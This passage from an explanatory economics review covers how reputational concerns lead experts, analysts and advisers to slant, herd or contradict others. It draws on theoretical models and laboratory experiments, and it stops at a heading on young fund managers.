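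Gentzkow and Shapiro look for this pattern where outcomes arrive quickly. When weather forecasters give a 20 per cent chance of rain, it rains about 20 per cent of the time. Weather forecasts also matter for practical decisions, which might explain their accuracy, so Gentzkow and Shapiro turn to sports, where feelings are strong and the stakes are usually small. After allowing for the betting odds, the sports editors of the New York Times picked the Giants more often than the average team between 1994 and 2000, and the Jets less often. Columnists at the Boston Globe favoured the local team more than average, but it was not their favourite. This evidence supports the theory only weakly, because it shows little bias where checking is easy but includes no comparison with similar subjects where checking is hard.

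Rival newspapers can supply the check. If each extra outlet makes a reader more likely to see a report exposing a false story, slant falls as outlets multiply and disappears when there are enough of them. But the outlets must be independent. When one owner controls them all and they are of the same quality, each repeats the original story, because a contradiction would reveal that none of them is excellent. Consistent with the theory, Gentzkow and Shapiro find that television coverage of Bush and Gore before the 2000 election was more even-handed in more competitive markets, though such markets may differ in other ways.

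Competition can also sort readers by opinion. Suppose half the readers are 75 per cent sure that the reform created jobs and the other half are 75 per cent sure that it didn't. If an ordinary newspaper slants towards the believers as before, a believer who follows it expects to be right about 79 per cent of the time, and a sceptic only 64 per cent. Sceptics will prefer a newspaper that slants the other way, and once the readers have separated, each newspaper has a reason to keep its slant. But the same market also has an equilibrium in which both newspapers are honest and readers divide evenly between them, and the theory does not predict which equilibrium will occur. If readers enjoyed having their beliefs confirmed, as in a rival theory by Mullainathan and Shleifer, competition would push reports closer to those beliefs.

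### Advice that decides whether the truth comes out

The chance that an expert's advice gets checked often depends on the advice itself, although so far we have assumed it doesn't. If an analyst persuades investors not to fund a start-up, nobody learns whether it would have succeeded. A referee who advises a journal to reject a paper keeps the paper obscure, so his verdict is also less likely to be checked.

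Camara models an audience that tries something out only if it seems promising enough after hearing the expert, and learns the truth only by trying it. As in the retail example, the expert doesn't know how able she is. With an average accuracy of 75 per cent, she can report honestly over these ranges of the audience's prior:

| When the audience learns the truth | Prior chance that the product is good |
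|---|---|
| Always | 25% to 75% |
| Only after a favourable report | 50% to 75% |
| Never | exactly 50% |

If the principal never learns the truth, even a slight lean in the prior makes honest advice impossible. The only remaining outcome is pooling, where experts give the same advice whatever they privately believe. This is because Camara's model has no experts who always tell the truth, whose occasional dissent would make dissent look good. If the principal learns the truth only after praise, the lower half of the range of priors that allow honesty disappears.

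Suppose that half of all film critics always judge correctly and the other half guess, and that audiences give a little-known director's film a 40 per cent chance of being good. A critic likes it, which raises her own estimate to 67 per cent. If she praises it, people will go and see it, and her expected reputation is 0.44, the same as for the analyst who reported bad signs against a prior of 60 per cent. If she pans it, nobody goes, so readers can judge her only by the fact that a bad review was more likely from a critic who is always right (60 per cent) than from one who is guessing (50 per cent). That puts her reputation at 0.55.

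She therefore pans a film she thinks is probably good. If audiences were going to see it anyway, panning it would give her an expected reputation of only 0.22, and she would be honest. Camara calls the result a barrier to entry, because it protects established names and hurts newcomers, who start with a low prior. Managers like Holmström's turn down projects to avoid being judged on them. The same problem limits what a firm can gain by replacing them with consultants, who can also protect their reputations by advising against projects.

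Other sources of information can reduce the barrier to honesty. Online reviews help because they reveal the truth whatever the critic wrote. A second critic helps if one bad review alone would keep audiences away, because a critic who liked the film expects people to go even if she pans it, since her rival probably liked it too. But if audiences would have gone despite one bad review, a second critic makes honesty harder, because two bad reviews might keep them away.

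A better reputation can also make an expert less believable, which Camara calls the "guru effect". Suppose people will see a film if they think it has at least a 25 per cent chance of being good, and the prior is again 40 per cent. A bad review from a critic with an average accuracy of 65 per cent lowers the chance to 26 per cent, so some people still go and find out whether the film is good, and the critic can be honest. A bad review from a critic with an accuracy of 75 per cent lowers it to 18 per cent, and nobody goes. Because the better critic's bad reviews stop people from checking them, readers can't believe them, although they could believe the weaker critic's.

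## When does reputation make experts follow others, and when does it make them stand out?

By the time an analyst publishes a forecast, clients have often read someone else's and will compare the two. Scharfstein and Stein (1990), in *Herd Behavior and Investment*, showed how such comparisons can lead managers to copy each other's investments and ignore good evidence of their own. The copying wastes information, but it makes sense for managers who worry about their reputation in the labour market.

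Their model has two managers who decide in turn, and it easily fits the retail example. Two analysts, Ruth and Sam, cover the same chain, and Ruth publishes before Sam. Clients think the chain has a 50 per cent chance of a good year and that each analyst has a 50 per cent chance of being able. Able analysts read the accounts correctly 80 per cent of the time, and the others guess. Neither Ruth nor Sam knows whether he or she is able.

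Scharfstein and Stein also assume that able managers make the same mistakes. If Ruth and Sam are both able, they see the same signs, so they are right together or wrong together, as they would be if the chain had hidden a fraud that no competent reader could spot. Guessers' mistakes have nothing in common. Clients can therefore learn about Sam both from whether he was right and from whether he agreed with Ruth. If they expect both analysts to be honest, this is how likely they will think it is that Sam is able:

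| Sam's forecast | If he turns out right | If he turns out wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Same as Ruth's | 65% | 46% |
| Different from Ruth's | 53% | 13% |

Sam loses little by being wrong along with Ruth, because two able analysts would also have been wrong together if the accounts were misleading. Being wrong alone is much worse for him. Able analysts never disagree, so a disagreement between Sam and Ruth proves that at least one of them is guessing, and the year's results suggest it is Sam.

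Now suppose Ruth forecasts a good year and Sam finds late payments. His evidence is as reliable as hers, so he thinks a good year is as likely as a bad one. His expected reputation is 33 per cent if he reports the late payments and 56 per cent if he copies Ruth, so he copies her. Keynes made a similar point about investors, whose reputations do better when they fail conventionally than when they succeed unconventionally. Clients who work this out ignore Sam's forecast, and his reputation stays at 50 per cent.

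### Do the errors have to match?

Scharfstein and Stein believed that this result depended on able managers sharing their mistakes. If mistakes are independent, clients learn nothing more about Sam from Ruth's forecast once they know how the year went. His reputation goes to 62 per cent if he is right and 29 per cent if he is wrong, whatever she said. When he is as likely to be right as wrong, he expects a reputation of 45 per cent from either forecast, so he has no reason to copy her.

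In a 2000 comment, also titled *Herd Behavior and Investment*, Ottaviani and Sørensen showed that this is true only because the clients initially put the chance of a good year at exactly 50 per cent. Suppose they had started at 60. Ruth's average accuracy is 65 per cent, so she can still be honest, and when she forecasts a good year the clients' estimate rises to 74 per cent. Sam's late payments cancel her good signs and bring his own estimate back to 60. Because he thinks a good year is more likely than a bad one, he expects a reputation of 0.48 from copying her and 0.42 from honesty. He copies her even though their mistakes are independent, and he would do the same if the clients had started at 51 per cent.

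Scharfstein and Stein assumed that a manager learns nothing about her own ability from her signal. In the example, that holds only when the prior is 50 per cent, since otherwise an analyst who finds the less expected signs has some reason to suspect she is a guesser. The assumption can't hold for both analysts, because even if it holds for Ruth, her forecast moves the clients' estimate away from 50 per cent before Sam makes his own forecast. Ottaviani and Sørensen add that if some analysts find nothing informative in the accounts, Sam may copy Ruth even when the assumption holds for her and mistakes are independent.

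A third analyst learns nothing from Sam's copied forecast, so she faces the same 74 per cent that he did and copies too. Ottaviani and Sørensen show that if mistakes are independent, a long enough line of such analysts is certain to end up herding, whatever the clients believed at the start.

This can cost clients money. Suppose again that a share earns £1 after a good year and loses £2 after a bad one, so it is worth buying only if the chance of a good year is above two-thirds. A client who buys a share in each of 100 chains that Ruth has praised makes about £21 on average. If Sam reported honestly, the client would skip the 43 chains where he found bad signs and make about £29.

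Shared mistakes still strengthen the tendency to copy, but they are not always necessary for it. This makes the theory easier to apply, because a concern for reputation can explain why economists had found that security analysts' errors tend to resemble each other, even if there was no unforeseeable common shock. Ottaviani and Sørensen also describe a case where shared mistakes are essential. If Ruth and Sam covered unrelated companies, he would learn nothing about his own company from her forecast. He would copy her optimism only if able analysts tended to err in the same direction, and it is hard to see why they would.

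### Copying because other people know something

People also copy each other when nobody is judging them. In 1992, Banerjee and, separately, Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch published models in which people copy others' choices because those choices are evidence. Economists now call this statistical herding. The investors in these models spend their own money and care only about profit.

Suppose investors decide one after another whether to buy a share that is equally likely to gain or lose £1. Each has private evidence that is right 65 per cent of the time, and each can see what earlier investors did but not why. If the first two buy, a third who has found bad signs will reason that two good signs outweigh one bad one, and buy too. Because she would have bought either way, her purchase reveals nothing about her evidence, so the fourth investor and everyone after that are in the same position.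 If investors follow their own evidence when the signs are evenly balanced, there is a 22 per cent chance that the crowd settles permanently on the wrong choice, even if a thousand investors together hold enough evidence to identify the right one. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch (1998), in *Learning from the behavior of others*, argue that this kind of learning helps explain fads and why large groups make mistakes.

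Each of these investors acts sensibly on what she knows. The waste arises because later investors see her decision but not her evidence. Sam's clients have a different problem, because he misreports evidence that they would pay for.

The two kinds of herding can look identical from outside, but an investor cares how much she stands to gain or lose, while Sam cares only about which outcome is more likely. In the example with the 60 per cent prior, an investor with Sam's evidence who stood to lose £2 or gain £1 would not buy, but Sam forecasts a good year anyway. An investor can also herd when an analyst would not. Suppose the prior is 50 per cent and a share earns £1.50 after a good year and loses £1 after a bad one. An investor who has seen Ruth buy will buy too, whatever her own evidence, because a 50 per cent chance of a good year is enough at those stakes. An analyst whose mistakes are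 independent has nothing to gain from hiding bad signs here and can report them. Ottaviani and Sørensen remark that giving the decision to someone who cares about reputation may therefore sometimes bring out more information.

*Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* presents a model in which experts who care about their reputations herd more when their information is highly correlated. This prediction is another way to distinguish them from people who are merely learning from others.

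### Experts who know how good they are

Ruth and Sam don't know their own ability. Experts often have some idea of theirs, and this can reverse the result. Ottaviani and Sørensen credit the point to a 1994 paper by Trueman on analysts' forecasts, and they work it out for an expert who knows her ability exactly.

A single analyst again faces clients who put the chance of a good year at 80 per cent. Half of analysts are able and are right 90 per cent of the time, and the other half guess. An analyst who doesn't know which kind she is can expect to be right only 70 per cent of the time, so she can't credibly report bad signs to clients who are 80 per cent sure. But an analyst who knows she is able and finds bad signs puts the chance of a bad year at 69 per cent, and she can credibly say so.

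Guessers then have a reason to disagree with their clients too. If only able analysts ever forecast a bad year, clients would take such a forecast as proof of ability, even if it turned out wrong. In equilibrium, guessers forecast a bad year about 19 per cent of the time, although they still put the chance of a good year at 80 per cent. This is anti-herding, or contradicting what others believe in order to look well informed. Clients still learn from the forecasts. They lower their estimate of the chance of a good year to 51 per cent after a bad forecast and raise it to 88 per cent after a good one, whereas they would have learned nothing from analysts who didn't know their own ability.

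Whether reputation makes experts follow others or stand out therefore depends largely on how much they privately know about their own ability. Ottaviani and Sørensen, building on work by Avery and Chevalier, calculate how much they must know to stand out. Suppose Sam has a private hint that he is good, such as a run of correct forecasts that he never published, while his clients still think there is a 50 per cent chance that he is able. Good and bad years seemed equally likely at first, Ruth has forecast a good year, and Sam has found signs of a bad one.

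| Sam's private estimate that he is able | What he does if able analysts' mistakes are independent | What he does if able analysts make the same mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| Below 55% | Copies Ruth | Copies Ruth |
| 55% to 67% | Contradicts her | Copies Ruth |
| Above 67% | Contradicts her | Contradicts her |

In the middle row, whether experts follow or stand out depends on Scharfstein and Stein's assumption about shared mistakes. Neither extreme is good for clients, because Sam wastes his evidence when he copies Ruth, and when analysts with an encouraging hint contradict her, some without one do the same to look as if they had it. Dassiou (1999) assumes that mistakes are perfectly shared and that managers know their own ability perfectly, and finds that an able manager who decides second always reports honestly, while one who decides first does so only sometimes.

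Ottaviani and Sørensen find that experts who know their own ability may or may not exaggerate, depending on what the evaluator thinks they are reporting. Take the analyst whose clients expect profits to grow by 4 per cent and whose accounts point to 10. An able analyst trusts the accounts and might forecast 9, while a weak one might forecast 5. If clients take these numbers as best estimates, they will see a forecast far from 4 as a sign of ability, so the analyst is tempted to exaggerate. If they take her number as a description of what the accounts showed, she leans towards 4 instead, though an abler analyst does so less.

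The pressure to stand out can also change over a career. In Prendergast and Stole's *Impetuous Youngsters and Jaded Old-Timers* (1996), a manager makes a series of investment decisions on one project and wants to appear to learn fast. At first he exaggerates his new information, because someone with good information would change course sharply. Eventually he becomes too conservative and won't change his investments even when new information justifies it, since a big change would suggest that his earlier decisions rested on poor information. The result does not depend on managers' attitudes to risk.

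Reputation can also make decision makers refuse help. *Anti-herding and strategic consultation* (Levy, 2004) studies decision makers with career concerns who combine their own information with other people's. They contradict the prior and others' recommendations too often, and some decide alone even though advice is free. An adviser who cares only about the outcome knows that the decision maker will use her recommendation badly, so she slants it to compensate. A firm could therefore get dishonest advice from an adviser with no career concerns, because the decision maker has them.

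### One prize for the best forecast

Contests reward standing out even when forecasters have no private information about their ability. Suppose ten forecasters all think a chain has an 80 per cent chance of a good year, and one prize goes to a forecaster who gets it right, chosen by lot if several do. If all ten forecast a good year, each has an 8 per cent chance of winning. A forecaster who alone switched to forecasting a bad year would have a 20 per cent chance. Forecasters will keep switching until eight forecast a good year and two a bad one, when everyone has a 10 per cent chance and nobody can gain by changing.

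Two of the ten then publish a forecast they think is probably wrong. The group as a whole still gives an accurate picture, since 80 per cent forecast a good year, but a client who follows only one of them may get bad advice.

Ottaviani and Sørensen show that, when experts' mistakes are independent, wanting to seem abler than one's rivals does not change what an expert reports. Once the truth is known, her report affects only what evaluators think of her, so she can't make her rivals look worse. A winner-take-all prize does push experts to stand out, because it is worth less when more of them give the same answer.

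It is hard to tell whether real forecasters stand out because they are competing in a contest or for other reasons. *Do forecasters really care about consensus?* uses an Israeli survey of firms' inflation forecasts that controlled what the firms learned about the consensus. It finds that the firms tended to move away from the consensus, but this alone does not show whether they wanted to look skilled.

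### Advisers who fear seeming biased

Experts may also worry that people will doubt their motives. In Morris's *Political Correctness* (2001), an unbiased adviser may hold back a true report because a biased adviser would say the same thing. Ottaviani and Sørensen group this paper with models of reputation for preferences rather than for good information.

Suppose a minister asks an economist whether to cut a housing subsidy. The minister has no prior view. She thinks a quarter of economists want the cut whatever the evidence, and the rest are unbiased, meaning they want what she wants. An unbiased economist's evidence is right 75 per cent of the time. This economist is unbiased, and her evidence favours the cut.

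If she recommends cutting the subsidy and is right, the minister's estimate of the chance that she is biased rises from 25 to 31 per cent, because biased economists always recommend the cut when it is right and honest ones sometimes don't. If she recommends the cut and is wrong, the estimate rises to 57 per cent. If she recommends keeping the subsidy, the estimate falls to zero, even if she is wrong, because a biased economist would never recommend that.

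She cares about the subsidy, so she may recommend the cut anyway. But if she expects to advise on more important questions later, she may prefer to protect her influence by keeping quiet. Her silence would make honesty harder for other economists. If half of the unbiased economists who favour the cut keep quiet, a correct recommendation to cut raises the minister's suspicion to 47 per cent instead of 31.

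An analyst who wants to look able always gains from being proved right, but this economist loses by it. She slants her advice away from whatever biased people say, whether or not the audience agrees with them. If the minister had expected the evidence to favour a cut, the economist would have contradicted her by recommending against it.

### Recommending a risk

Senior experts might take fewer risks because they have more to lose. *Reputational Conservatism in Expert Advice* models this with an expert who recommends either a safe option, such as an established treatment, or a risky one, such as a new procedure. If she recommends the safe option, nobody learns whether the risky one would have worked, and the model assumes that her reputation doesn't change. If she recommends the risky one, the organisation is more likely to try it when her reputation is higher. If it does, the result raises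 or lowers her reputation.

She will recommend the risk only if she is confident enough that it will succeed. If success would add *G* to her reputation and failure would take away *L*, the confidence she needs is

*L* ÷ (*G* + *L*).

In the original retail example, able experts are right 90 per cent of the time and others 60 per cent. An expert with a reputation of 50 per cent rises to 60 after a success and falls to 20 after a failure. She stands to gain 10 points or lose 30, so she needs to be 75 per cent sure of success (30 ÷ 40) before recommending a risk. An expert with a reputation of 80 per cent would rise only to 86 but fall to 50, so she needs to be 84 per cent sure. One with a reputation of 20 per cent needs to be only 66 per cent sure. Senior experts would therefore recommend risks less often than juniors but succeed more often when they did.

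The result holds only if the loss from failure grows, relative to the gain from success, as reputation rises. If people learned more about highly regarded experts from their successes than from their failures, senior experts would take more risks. How strongly the expert cares about her reputation doesn't affect the threshold, provided that nothing else rewards her. A bonus for success lowers the threshold. If the bonus were worth 20 points of reputation to the expert with a reputation of 50, she would need to be only 50 per cent sure.

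The paper's explanation is partly that organisations act on senior experts' advice more often, which exposes their failures. But the chance that the organisation takes the advice scales the possible gain and loss equally, so it cancels out of the calculation and only the sizes of the gain and loss matter. The calculation also takes those sizes as given. If the audience punished failure more harshly as experts grew more selective, as Holmström's employers do, these experts could be more cautious than the formula suggests.

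*Unpacking the Conditions of Reputational Herding* makes the opposite prediction, that experts with high reputations herd less, because they trust their own evidence more and a bad outcome harms them less. The two predictions are about different choices. A highly regarded analyst who disagrees with a colleague will be judged at the end of the year whatever she says, so she may as well trust her evidence. But a highly regarded doctor can avoid being judged by recommending the established treatment.

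### Choosing between two speakers

In most of these models, the expert's reward is the evaluator's opinion of her. But often her reward depends on a choice the evaluator then makes, such as which of two people to hire or believe. *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* shows that rewarding experts through such a choice can make honesty possible. The paper mainly applies this to people comparing the answers of two AI chatbots, but the argument holds for any judge who must pick one of two speakers.

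Suppose a judge is choosing between two speakers, an expert who knows the truth and a quack who knows nothing. Both want the judge to pick them. The question is how much a company's sales changed last year, and every figure from −10 to +10 per cent is equally likely. The judge has her own rough estimate, which is never more than 5 percentage points off, so she can reject any speaker whose claim is more than 5 points from it.

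The quack's safest claim is zero, because it will be within 5 points of the judge's estimate half the time, while a claim of +10 will be that close only a quarter of the time. If the judge tosses a coin whenever both speakers' claims are plausible, the quack will stick to moderate claims. The expert's honesty then can't be part of an equilibrium, because a judge who knew that quacks avoided extreme claims would trust those claims more, and the quack would want to start making them.

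The judge can remove the quack's reason to be moderate by favouring the more extreme claim when both are plausible. In the equilibrium, if the quack's claim is plausible, she picks him about 42 per cent of the time when he claims zero and about 83 per cent of the time when he claims +10. The extreme claim is plausible less often, so his overall chance is 21 per cent either way. He spreads his claims evenly across the range, just as the truth is spread, and the expert does best by telling the truth. Two plausible claims are then equally likely to come from the expert, so the judge loses nothing by favouring the more extreme one. She picks the expert 79 per cent of the time, and no other procedure, including a longer debate, would let her do better.

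This result depends heavily on the judge favouring the more extreme claim when speakers are equally credible. She loses nothing by doing so, but gains nothing at that moment either. If she rewarded equally credible speakers equally, they would again be drawn towards moderate claims. There are also equilibria in which neither speaker says anything informative and the judge picks at random.

A good reputation makes the quack more cautious even when the expert is honest. Suppose the judge starts out thinking that one speaker is twice as likely as the other to be the expert. If that speaker is the quack, he keeps his claims between −5 and +5, but if the other speaker is the quack, he still uses the whole range.

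## Do people give biased reports in controlled experiments?

In a laboratory, researchers can give an expert her evidence and compare it with her report, which they can rarely do elsewhere. Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani did this in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, which closely follows the model of one expert and one evaluator.

They used balls with a coloured core hidden inside a coloured shell. The core stands for the truth and the shell for the expert's signal, and each can be blue or orange. A ball comes from one of two urns with equal probability. In the informative urn, every shell matches its core. In the other, half the shells are blue and half are orange, and a shell gives no clue to its core. Each urn holds ten balls, and six or eight of them have blue cores, so the prior probability of a blue core is 60 or 80 per cent.

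One participant, the reporter, sees the shell and tells another, the evaluator, that it is blue or orange. The evaluator then sees the core and estimates the chance that the ball came from the informative urn. This estimate is the reporter's reputation, and she earns one cent for each percentage point. The evaluator is paid for accuracy. The odds match those in the retail example where able analysts are always right and the rest guess, so honesty can be an equilibrium when the prior is 60 per cent but not when it is 80.

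The experimenters simplified the game in two ways. A reporter who saw a blue shell had to say so, so she could lie only about orange, the less likely colour. She also had to choose before seeing the shell whether to report its true colour or say "blue" regardless. The 94 participants kept the same role for 64 rounds, with a new random partner each round and a prior that changed every 16 rounds. The results come from the second half of each session, when people had some practice.

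Reporters chose the honest plan 49 per cent of the time when the prior was 60 per cent, but 37 per cent of the time when it was 80 per cent. The theory predicts a difference in this direction, and the difference was too large to attribute to chance. But most plans were dishonest even where honesty could have been an equilibrium.

The payoffs explain part of this. Given how the evaluators behaved, a reporter who saw an orange shell at the lower prior earned only about 2 cents more, on average, by reporting it truthfully. At the higher prior, she earned about 10 cents more by lying. Reporters lied more often at the higher prior as they gained experience, but experience made no difference at the lower one.

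The averages also combine people who behaved very differently. About 41 per cent of reporters lied most of the time at both priors, which fits the theory because pooling is also an equilibrium at the lower prior of 60 per cent. About 30 per cent were honest most of the time at both, although honesty cost them money at the higher prior. The experimenters suggest that these people disliked lying, which the model does not include. Only 15 per cent, or about seven people, were mostly honest at the lower prior and mostly dishonest at the higher one. The rest followed no clear pattern.

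### How evaluators misjudged the reporters

The table compares the evaluators' average estimates with those of an ideal evaluator who knew how often reporters lied and applied Bayes' rule.

| Report and core | Prior 60%: evaluators | Prior 60%: ideal | Prior 80%: evaluators | Prior 80%: ideal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Orange", core orange | 59% | 67% | 59% | 67% |
| "Orange", core blue | 15% | 0% | 17% | 0% |
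| "Blue", core blue | 54% | 57% | 56% | 55% |
| "Blue", core orange | 35% | 40% | 30% | 44% |

Reports of orange could not be lies, and the median estimates for them were close to the ideal ones, though a minority of poor estimates pulled the averages away. The serious mistake is in the bottom row. Evaluators judged wrong reports of blue more harshly at the higher prior than at the lower one. They should have been more forgiving at the higher prior, because so many reporters there said "blue" whatever they saw that a wrong report of blue was weak evidence about the reporter.

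Evaluators seem to have mistaken accuracy for honesty. When eight cores in ten are blue, a reporter who always says "blue" is right 80 per cent of the time, while an honest one is right only 75 per cent. Reports matched the core in 76 per cent of rounds at the higher prior and 66 per cent at the lower, so evaluators trusted reporters more at the higher prior, even though reporters lied more there. The experimenters showed that a learning model that includes this confusion reproduces the evaluators' behaviour, whereas a model of correct learning does not.

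The evaluators' mistake made lying less profitable. At the higher prior, a reporter who saw an orange shell gained about 10 cents by lying, compared with about 22 cents if the evaluators had been ideal. But 10 cents is still a reason to lie. At the lower prior, harsh treatment of wrong reports might have made honesty the better choice, but evaluators were not especially harsh there.

### Replacing the evaluators with computers

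A reporter who doubts that the evaluator will believe her has less reason to be honest. To find out how much this mattered, the experimenters paired new groups of reporters with computerised evaluators, which always applied Bayes' rule. In one version, which 47 people played, the computer took every report at face value. At the lower prior, honesty paid about 22 cents more than lying after an orange shell, and the share of honest plans rose from 49 to about 66 per cent. At the higher prior, where lying still paid more, the share was about the same as with human evaluators.

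Another 48 people reported to computers that started with no fixed estimate of how honest reporters were and updated it from experience. These reporters behaved like those who faced human evaluators, at both priors. At the lower prior, honesty paid slightly better at the start, and consistent honesty would have raised the computers' estimate, making honesty pay better still. But reporters chose to lie 46 per cent of the time in the first 16 rounds, so the estimate never rose.

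Honesty was therefore the usual choice only when the outcome was uncertain and the evaluator was certain to believe the report, and even then about a third of the plans were dishonest. In earlier experiments on advisers with a stake in the decision, the setting Crawford and Sobel analysed, people generally told more of the truth than the theory predicts. The experimenters suggest this may be because an adviser and her listener both gain from honesty when their interests match, whereas a reporter and an evaluator always have different goals.

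### When evaluators also hear how confident the experts are

In *Strategic Expert Committees and the Markets That Assess Them*, Renes and Visser (2024) studied evaluators who never learned the truth, unlike those in the crystal-ball experiment, who always did. Their 282 participants were mostly economics or business students. Half of them formed committees of two, which decided whether to go ahead with a project that would gain 110 points or lose 120, with equal probability. Each member had private evidence about the project, which was always right for the two-thirds of members who were able and no better than a coin toss for the rest. The members could discuss their evidence in a private chat, and the project went ahead only if both voted for it.

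If the members' evidence conflicted, it cancelled out, and going ahead with the project lost 5 points on average. As with Ruth and Sam, a conflict also proved that at least one member was guessing. An evaluator who saw a project go ahead could infer that the members had probably agreed, and so think better of them. This gave members who earned points for the evaluators' ratings of their ability a reason to go ahead despite a conflict. The theory predicted that they would do so about a third of the time, and that members with nothing to gain from ratings never would.

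In fact, both kinds of committee went ahead about equally often when their evidence conflicted. Evaluators gave higher ratings to committees that went ahead, so the incentive existed, but it did not noticeably change the decisions. Some members may simply have liked the gamble, since people who described themselves as more willing to take risks voted for it more often. Members misreported their evidence to each other in fewer than 1 per cent of cases.

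In half of the experiment, members also told the evaluators how confident they were in the decision, on a scale from "very doubtful" to "very confident". Members could claim any level of confidence, so in theory these statements should be uninformative when ratings affect pay, because everyone would claim whatever earned the best rating. Members did inflate their confidence, saying "very confident" 71 per cent of the time when ratings affected their pay and 28 per cent when they did not. But the statements still carried some information. About 55 per cent of the members paid for ratings revealed almost nothing about whether their evidence had conflicted, while the others still sounded noticeably less confident after a conflict.

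Evaluators relied on these statements more than on the decisions. When ratings did not affect members' pay, saying "very confident" instead of expressing doubt raised a member's rating by about 33 points out of 100, while going ahead with the project raised it by about 5. When ratings did affect pay, the gain from saying "very confident" fell to about 22 points, so evaluators allowed for some of the exaggeration. They were right on average, since their mean rating was 68 and 68 per cent of members were able. Evaluators who saw only the decisions rated members too low, by about 4 points when ratings affected pay and 7 when they did not.

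Renes and Visser also used a measure from information theory to calculate how much the ratings reduced uncertainty about ability. With confidence statements, ratings removed about 2.5 per cent of the initial uncertainty when members had no reason to impress anyone, and about 0.5 per cent when they did. Without statements, ratings removed almost none. The comparisons are imperfect because the sessions with neither statements nor pay for ratings took place in 2023 and the others in 2015.

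Evaluators should not necessarily see everything a committee does. Renes and Visser describe a 2018 experiment by Fehrler and Hughes in which opening the discussion to outsiders made members share less information and become less willing to change their minds. In a 2017 experiment by Falk and Zimmermann, people who chose consistently earned a better reputation, but consistency could make their decisions worse.

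### Agreeing with the person who sets the pay

In the crystal-ball experiment, the evaluator had no opinion to agree with, so a reporter gained nothing by pleasing them. In the ingratiation experiment by Robin and colleagues, workers could earn more by agreeing with their manager. The 500 students who took part rated a painting, a piece of reggae music, a carbon tax and a proposal to regularise illegal immigrants from 1 to 100. Workers then learned the manager's rating of one of these, answered two quiz questions, and could revise their own rating.

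When a worker and the manager had started with different ratings, the worker moved closer to the manager's rating 57 per cent of the time, compared with 32 per cent when a random draw decided the payment. People who said an opinion mattered to them changed it less. The lower payment was 5 points and the higher was 10, and charging workers one point to revise a rating raised the share who left it unchanged from 37 to 64 per cent. When payment was random, almost everyone who faced the charge left their rating unchanged.

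The managers received a fixed payment whomever they chose, so they had little reason to favour agreement. Yet when workers couldn't revise their ratings, having the opinion closest to the manager's raised a worker's chance of the higher payment by about 22 percentage points, while having the best quiz score raised it by 32. When managers knew that workers could revise their ratings, the effect of agreement fell to about 10 points. Among the 71 managers whose choices the experimenters could classify, 20 rewarded only the score, 22 rewarded both and 10 rewarded only agreement.

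When managers' pay depended on the workers' scores, managers gave more weight to performance, but agreeing with them still helped workers, who conformed as much as before. The evidence is less clear on whether measuring performance better would help. The 2012 working paper reported that managers gave the score more weight when the quiz was more reliable, with more questions and the same ones for every worker. The published version, *Ingratiation* (Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval, 2014), concludes that the more reliable quiz had little effect.

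### When people must justify their judgments

Psychologists have studied a related pressure called accountability, the expectation of having to justify one's judgments to someone else. According to Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of a 1985 paper by the psychologist Philip Tetlock, people generally want to keep the approval and respect of those they answer to. They can seek that approval by agreeing if they know what the other person thinks, but may have to prepare a good argument if they don't.

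There is some evidence that accountability can reduce bias, and some that it can pull people's reports towards their audience's views. *The social context of accountability*, a thesis on staff appraisals, cites a 1983 finding by Tetlock that people who had to account for their views in an ambiguous situation thought harder and showed less of the bias common in appraisals. *Do the Right Thing* put working staff from several advertising agencies into a simulated meeting about an advertisement, and found that accountability could lead them to stress what the people they answered to would accept, at the expense of the most accurate information.

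These findings match the advice that a manager should hide her opinion until a worker has finished his research. They also go further, because Prendergast's worker does research only if his pay depends on it, while Tetlock's subjects thought harder merely because they would have to explain themselves. But someone might weigh the evidence carefully and still omit from her report whatever her audience would dislike.

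Accountability does not reliably improve judgment either. Lerner and Tetlock (1999), in *Accounting for the effects of accountability*, reviewed a large body of experiments to examine when accountability reduces people's biases, has no effect or makes them worse. Lerner (2003) found simple answers inadequate and proposed a framework combining several factors. Hall (2015) lists studies that linked accountability to more age stereotyping, wasted resources and flawed performance evaluations. In discussing calls for more accountability after the failure over Iraq's supposed weapons, the National Academies called accountability "no panacea" and recommended testing any remedy in carefully controlled field trials.

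### What students with coloured balls can't show

The crystal-ball experiment shows that paying people for seeming well informed leads many of them to misreport, even when no one has a stake in the decision. It can't show whether professionals misreport more or less often than the participants did. An analyst has far more at stake than 10 cents, which should make her more tempted to misreport. But she also deals with the same clients for years, and clients who see her whole record can judge her on more than one forecast.

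Reputation in these experiments also lasts only one round. A computer draws a new ability for each participant every round, so a bad rating has no later consequences and she learns nothing about herself from it. Professionals keep their reputations, and those with some idea of how good they are may contradict their audience to prove it. Reporters in the crystal-ball experiment could not do this, because they knew nothing about which urn they had and could lie only towards the more likely colour.

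The reporters' evidence was also unmistakable. A reporter who sees an orange shell and says "blue" knows she is lying, and about 30 per cent of reporters almost always refused to. An analyst who finds a few late payments must judge how much they matter, and she may persuade herself that they don't without feeling dishonest. If so, a dislike of lying would protect her clients less than it protected the evaluators.

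The advertising study partly closes this gap, since its subjects were professionals doing a familiar task, though their meeting was simulated. Accountability affected them quite differently from how it had affected subjects in earlier laboratory studies, which is a reason for caution about applying students' results to professionals.

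## Do analysts, fund managers and officials shade their advice?

Outside the laboratory, experts often agree with each other, and it is hard to tell why. Suppose ten analysts forecast that a retail chain's profits will grow by between 7 and 9 per cent. A rival then opens next door to half the chain's shops, and profits grow by only 2 per cent. All ten forecasts were too high, by much more than they differed from each other. The analysts may have copied each other, but they would have made the same mistake if each had honestly read the same accounts.

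*How does informational heterogeneity affect the quality of forecasts?* (2009) describes an analysis of 17 years of company earnings forecasts, which were closer to each other than to the actual earnings. It also cites an estimate that about 75 per cent of analysts tend to herd, while about 10 per cent anti-herd. *Experts' earning forecasts* treats a similar pattern as strong evidence of herding, but concedes that competent analysts with the same information would naturally converge as that information improved. The analysts it studied were further from the truth when their forecasts were more spread out, but they tended to be wrong even when they agreed perfectly.

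Reputation is only one possible cause of agreement. *Herd Behavior and Cascading in Capital Markets* (Hirshleifer and Teoh, 2003) also considers investors and analysts who learn from each other, and people whose payoffs depend directly on what others do. Researchers have no record of what an analyst privately thought of the accounts, so they look for indirect signs. Some compare people who have a lot to lose from a mistake with people who have less to lose. Others check whether forecasts miss in the direction that shading would produce. At the US Federal Reserve, researchers were able to compare what the same committee said before and after its members learned that the public would read their words.

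### Young fund managers

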